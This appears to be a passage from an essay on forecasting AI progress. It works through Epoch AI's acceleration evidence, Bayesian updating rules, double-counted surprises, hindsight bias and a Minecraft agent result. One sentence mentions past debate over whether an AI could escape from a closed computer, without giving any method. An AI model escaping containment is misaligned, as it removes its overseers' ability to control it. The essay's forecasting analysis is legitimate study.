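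Epoch AI puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 on the index and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167, an average rise of about 12 points a year. The best score rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. This acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier, a gain that would take about five months at the later rate.

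Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the apparent speed-up more carefully. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the following months, added another data point and repeated both steps. This is a better test than checking which curve fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly.

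Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Across these three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizons, so a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time. Several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well on individual measures, so the data aren't enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating.

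The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML coding benchmark, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restrictive conditions. If so, some of the speed-up on the other measures may come from models getting better at using tools and correcting their own mistakes, which matters a lot in a task with thirteen steps. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

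The three measures that sped up also provide less independent support than they seem to, because they draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning best. Fithian's analysis suggests that METR's scale also exaggerated growth in 2024. The evidence for a faster pace in mathematics and programming is strong, but it is much weaker evidence about writing or work that depends on judgement.

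### Why a higher score is not a wider range

The capabilities index doesn't measure how many kinds of task a model can do. A model can gain points by making fewer mistakes on the same kinds of problem, but not by learning a kind of task that no benchmark in the index covers. The rise from 125.8 to 167 also doesn't mean that Astra can do a third more than GPT-4, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and Epoch AI could add 1,000 to every score without losing any information.

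Reducing a model's abilities to one number also hides which ones it gained and lost. SIMA 2, for example, gained the ability to play 3D games but got worse at science, mathematics and coding, so its score would have fallen on an index built from tests in those subjects.

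## How much a surprise should change a forecast

A forecaster surprised by a new ability has to decide how much to change the next forecast, whether the ability arrived suddenly or only seemed to. They can use probability theory to calculate this exactly if they can say what they believed beforehand and how likely the result was under each explanation. But people rarely write these down, and they don't remember them reliably.

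### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an AI will kill Minecraft's Ender Dragon by the end of 2028 while playing from the screen image. A company is about to announce the result of an easier test, and she thinks a success is 80% likely. She plans to move to 45% after a success and to 20% after a failure. On average, her probability after the announcement will be

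$$0.8 \times 45\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

which is what she believes today. The same has to hold for any consistent plan. If the dragon dies, it dies either in a world where the test succeeded or in one where it failed. So for any event *H* and any evidence *E*,

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

If she had planned to move to 60% after a success, the average would be 52%, and she should already be saying 52%.

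Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, because they believed witches pretend to be innocent. Someone who treats every fast AI result as a sign of acceleration, and every quiet month as a sign that a breakthrough is coming, reasons the same way.

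A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. *Threshold Martingale* (2021) explains that a forecast with this property already includes everything the forecaster knows about the next forecast.

### Why the direction can still be predictable

The rule restricts only the average change in a forecast. The forecaster above is 80% sure she will raise her probability, which is consistent with the rule because an 80% chance of a five-point rise balances a 20% chance of a 20-point fall.

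A reader's comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives an example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and a prediction market gives the probability that a zero will come up within ten days. The probability starts at 65%. If no zero appears, it falls to 61% after the first roll, then to 57%, 52%, 47% and eventually zero. This decline is predictable, but nobody could profit from predicting it, because each day there is also a 10% chance that the probability will jump to 100%.

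A forecaster can even expect to become more confident in something she thinks won't happen. Say a firm sees a 50% chance that a suitable AI product will come out next year and, if one does, a 20% chance that the firm will halve its accounting staff. Without the product, the firm won't cut staff. It therefore puts the chance of the cut at 10% today and will raise that to 20% if the product appears, though the cut will still be unlikely.

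There is a limit to how often such rises can happen. Call today's probability *p*, and suppose there is a chance *c* that it will later be at least *k* times as high. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, its average will be at least *c* × *kp*. The average has to equal *p*, so

$$c \cdot kp \le p \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \le \frac{1}{k}$$

A probability can therefore have at most a 50% chance of doubling and at most a 10% chance of growing tenfold. The accounting firm is exactly at the limit for doubling. The same limits apply to doubt, so someone who is 99% sure should see at most a 10% chance of their doubt ever growing from 1% to 10%.

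Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities exactly as probability theory requires, goes all the way from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad should jump to 100% in only about one of 43 comparable cases. One jump could be bad luck, but several with unrelated causes would be strong evidence that the original probabilities were too low.

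Most published AI timelines are median dates, and the rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2040. Her median is 2030. When she learns which year is right, her median will either stay at 2030 or move to 2040, so on average it will move four years later. Only her mean date, 2034, has to stay the same on average.

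Even with mean dates, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether forecasters are revising them rationally. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a quantity can take a wide enough range of values, then for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, there is some situation in which a rational person would be very likely to produce it. The fall in AI Impacts' median date from 2060 to 2042 over three surveys therefore doesn't prove on its own that researchers had been reasoning badly.

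### Whether forecasters move too slowly

If forecasters took in news too slowly, their forecasts would have momentum, meaning a rise yesterday would make a rise today more likely. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests for this in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Overall, a rise was more often followed by a fall, probably because forecasts based on a few people's predictions jump around at random. Questions with many forecasters showed slight momentum from one day to the next, but it disappeared after two days.

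The test is reassuring about how forecasters handle news from day to day across many topics, but it could easily miss a bias that takes years to show, such as a community's tendency to put the arrival of human-level AI a little too late.

Augenblick and Rabin use a test that doesn't depend on the time between forecasts. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. For a Bayesian, total movement should on average equal the total reduction in uncertainty. For example, the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the probability goes straight to zero, a movement of 0.0625. The average movement is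 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

They applied this test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. These people's forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, which points to overreaction. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this carries over to AI, forecasters should pay less attention to weekly announcements and more to the few results they had considered nearly impossible, such as Minerva's 50% on MATH.

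### Forecasts were too slow before, so move every date earlier?

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and several other benchmarks. They may also be underestimating it everywhere else, in which case every forecast date should move closer. How strongly the misses support this conclusion depends on how likely they would have been if forecasters had no such bias.

This is easiest to calculate with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in five, or 20%. To update them, a forecaster multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

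$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{bias})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no bias})}$$

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that forecasters of AI benchmarks have a slow bias. A score then comes in far above the forecast. She thinks that a result this high would happen 40% of the time if there was a bias but only 5% of the time otherwise, so it is eight times likelier under bias. Her odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. The following year's result is on target, which she considers half as likely under bias, and the odds fall to 1 to 1. All these numbers are illustrative:

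| Evidence | Odds of a slow bias | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One surprise | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One surprise, then one result on target | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two surprises with separate causes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two surprises with the same cause | About 2 to 1 | About 67% |

The last two rows differ because the second surprise has to be judged in light of the first. Once a new model has beaten expectations on school mathematics, it will probably beat them on university exam questions too, whether or not forecasters have a bias. The second result is about equally likely either way, so its ratio is about 1 and it barely changes the odds. The same applies to the four AI results that surprised the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Counting them as four separate surprises would multiply the odds by 4,096 instead of a number nearer eight.

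People can double-count opinions in the same way. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears one person after another say they now believe a claim. If these people all rely on the same piece of technical evidence, she may overshoot by updating each time. In that case, she should undo some of the updates instead of extrapolating the trend.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the forecasters were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow, without leaning in either direction. A result far above the range is likely in that case too, but the remedy then is to widen the range, which puts more probability on both early and late dates. Prieto found this kind of overconfidence on Metaculus, with no overall bias toward predicting slow progress.

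Even a real bias may apply only to some questions. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016, for example, were too optimistic about when robots would fold laundry, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Many forecasters today know about the misses of 2022 and have already adjusted for them, so correcting their forecasts again would count the same evidence twice.

If a bias is probable but not certain, the correction should be partial. Suppose the published forecast for a milestone is an average wait of six years, and a slow bias would mean the true average is four. If the probability of bias is 67%, the expected wait is 4.7 years, and at 50% it is five. One startling result would therefore justify moving this date about 16 months earlier, and a later result on target would reverse part of that change.

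### A jump in level or a faster rate

A surprise can mean that AI is further along than people thought, that it is moving faster, or both, and these have different effects on later dates. Take METR's time horizons. If the horizon is *h* hours now and doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches *H* hours is

$$t = d \times \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

Going from 16 hours (two working days) to 160 hours (about a month of full-time work) requires 3.3 doublings. That takes 23 months at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, or 13 months at four months per doubling, which is close to its later estimate for growth since 2023.

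| | Wait until 160 hours | Wait until 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours now, doubling every 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |
| One-off jump to 32 hours, then doubling every 7 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| 16 hours now, doubling every 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |

A one-off doubling brings the forecast date forward by one doubling time, here seven months, however distant the target is. The faster rate brings it forward by ten months for a target of 160 hours and by 20 months for a target of 1,600 hours. A forecaster who mistakes a one-off jump for a faster rate will therefore make larger errors for more distant targets.

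One result can't distinguish a one-off jump from a faster trend. If one time horizon jumps to 32 hours and then doubles every seven months, while another starts at 16 hours and doubles every four, the second takes about nine months to catch up, at 81 hours. A measurement taken then would fit either explanation, so a forecaster needs several to estimate the growth rate. They also have to be fairly precise, which METR's task suite doesn't allow at these lengths, so it may take a while to tell which explanation is right.

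In the meantime, the likely cause of a surprise can help forecasters judge whether the rate of progress has risen. A better harness usually gives a one-off gain, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A lasting change in how developers train models, or AI that speeds up AI research, could raise the rate. Epoch AI's data suggest that reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster rate.

### What people remember having expected

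All these calculations depend on the earlier forecast, and people misremember their forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When the students later tried to recall their answers, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Someone with this bias, now known as hindsight bias, will underestimate how surprising a result was and so learn too little from it.

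*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes two developments its author had failed to foresee: a product like ChatGPT made many more people worry about AI, and companies routinely connected early general-purpose systems to the internet. People had previously spent a lot of time discussing whether an AI could escape from a closed computer. Afterwards both developments felt foreseeable, but the author wonders whether that is hindsight bias. One reader pointed to his own publications from 2015 and 2018, which had already argued that companies would have a financial incentive to deploy ever more capable systems. So at least one of the developments was foreseeable, though that doesn't show that the author could have picked out the right argument among all the wrong ones.

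The essay suggests checking whether the parts of a forecast fit together. For example, it is odd to predict an AI that converses like ChatGPT and also predict that hardly anyone outside the field will have changed their mind about AI. Imagining such a world in detail might have revealed the inconsistency.

Selective memory can bias forecasters in the opposite direction. An AI success makes news, while a missed forecast date passes without any event to report. Suppose that of 20 forecast events, five came early, five came late and ten came on time. If people remember four of the early events and only one of the late ones, they may wrongly conclude that the forecasts were biased towards slow progress. Checking a full list of forecasts recorded at the start, such as the 2016 survey's 32 milestones, avoids this problem.

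A third trap is feeling surprised by something that one had predicted. For example, Faldor and colleagues show a bridge that the Gemini agents built across a lava lake, with basalt patching a gap that a fireball had blown in it. Such a picture can make an ability feel much more real than a probability on paper did. But if someone thought beforehand that the evidence *E* was likely, it can't justify much of a change:

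$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

A person who gave 90% to the result and 40% to some further event can raise the 40% to no more than 44% after seeing the result. If she now feels closer to 70%, either the feeling is wrong or one of her earlier numbers was. It may well have been a number, because people sometimes give a probability to an abstract description and only think through what it would mean when they see it up close. If so, she should correct the number, even if the change looks inconsistent with her earlier forecast. But she should correct it for every foreseeable demonstration at once, or the next one will surprise her in the same way.

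### Ignorance is not a forecast of no change

Forecasters can also update too little because they want to be modest. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He thought he was being radically uncertain. In hindsight, he says, he put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He concludes that ignorance never justifies assuming in practice that things will stay basically the same.

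A small calculation supports him. Aaronson had described his uncertainty as being "in the exponent", meaning he didn't know even roughly how many zeros the number of years had. Suppose someone takes this literally and divides the probability evenly among 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. The first ten years then get a 25% chance, which is far too high to treat as remote.

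Aaronson also partly defends his earlier self on the grounds that hardly anyone foresaw what would come from training ever larger neural networks. He says that Yudkowsky wrongly expected someone to find a revolutionary key to AI, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was closer to the truth but gave dates too precise to seem the product of a sound method. Yet Aaronson had come close to the central idea himself. In 2014 he thought that training on all the text on the internet should produce a far better chatbot, but he assumed that the experts had some good reason for not trying it. In a comment below the post, the AI researcher Peter Norvig says that some of Kurzweil's predictions seem to rest on little more than extending exponential curves, but admits that they have turned out better than his own.

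"No change" is still a very good forecast over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in its tournament didn't, on average, beat it. Aaronson's warning matters more over decades, and it isn't a reason to expect any particular change. Someone who knows very little should spread their probability widely rather than put it all on the most dramatic possibility.

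The opposite mistake is to see one's probability rise year after year and jump to where the trend seems to lead. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that a steady rise can be correct. Its example is someone who expects either a catastrophe from AI or, at some random time before then, a solution that makes AI safe. Their probability of catastrophe should rise slightly with each month that passes without a solution, and fall sharply if a solution is proven. As with the die, many small rises balance a possible large fall. Someone who jumped to 100% after a few rises would be ignoring that possible fall.

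According to the essay, a full update is still right when a belief rested on one specific obstacle that has since gone. If someone thought that AI couldn't finish Minecraft only because no model could pursue a plan for longer than an hour, a single verified run of a full day refutes that reason. They should drop the belief at once rather than lower their confidence by a few points a year.

### Reading the Minecraft result

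How much the Gemini agents' dragon kill should change a forecast depends first on what the forecaster already knew. Someone who had read about the two community runs in September and thought it 85% likely that a large AI company would soon do the same learns little from hearing that it happened. By the bound above, the news can multiply any of her other probabilities by at most about 1.18.

The following numbers are for a forecaster who hadn't heard of the September runs. They are again only illustrative:

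| Claim | Before | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can pursue one goal for a day if they can retry | 50% | 6 | 86% |
| An AI will kill the dragon from the screen image by the end of 2028 | 40% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Agents can do day-long jobs that allow only one attempt | 20% | 1.2 | 23% |
| An AI will finish a random world in under ten minutes by the end of 2028 | 3% | 1.5 | 4% |

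The ratio for the first claim is large because the run tested that claim almost directly. The run provides little evidence about using the screen image, which the agents never saw. It is even weaker evidence about jobs that allow one attempt, since the team died so often. A forecaster may prefer other ratios, but choosing one for each claim prevents general amazement from raising confidence in all of them equally.

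If she later reads about the September runs, she shouldn't apply the same ratios again. Those runs also relied on models that could plan a long game and act through software, so much of what made them possible also made the Gemini run possible. They still add some evidence because they came from other developers with different tools. Tom's Hardware also mentions that GPT-6 Astra had recently cleared the Orc starting zone in World of Warcraft, also without screenshots. That is mostly further evidence that models can play through text interfaces.

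She should also consider that teams are more likely to announce successes than failures. If 20 teams each had a 5% chance of killing the dragon, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. The first dragon kill by any team is therefore weaker evidence about a typical system than it seems. This bias is less of a problem for the Gemini run because it was the team's first launch, but other companies may have tried and failed without publishing anything.

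If someone in 2022 expected the dragon to die in 2030, its death in 2026 took half as long as they expected. They shouldn't halve the wait they expect for everything else, because this is one surprise about one kind of task. To work out whether they tend to expect progress to be too slow, they should count it alongside their forecasts that were on target or too early. The run also can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, because Voyager's diamond tool in 2023 and the dragon in 2026 involved different goals and different harnesses. To measure a rate, someone would have to put successive models through the same set-up and compare how long they take or how often they die.

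Faldor and colleagues report that the player who struck the final blow had 2.5 of 20 health points left. If that player had died first, the team could have tried again, which would probably have made the run somewhat longer. The run's exact duration therefore matters much less than the fact that the agents were still making progress after a day.

Reliability is where another run would teach the most. Suppose the forecaster began with no idea of the success rate and considered every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. After one success in one launch, she should still see a 25% chance that the rate is below one half. She can also work out in advance what a second launch would do. She expects it to succeed with a probability of two thirds, which would lower the 25% to 12.5%, while a failure would raise it to 50%. The average of the two is

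$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 12.5\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 50\% = 25\%$$

If she writes these numbers down before the second launch, hindsight can't change what she expected.
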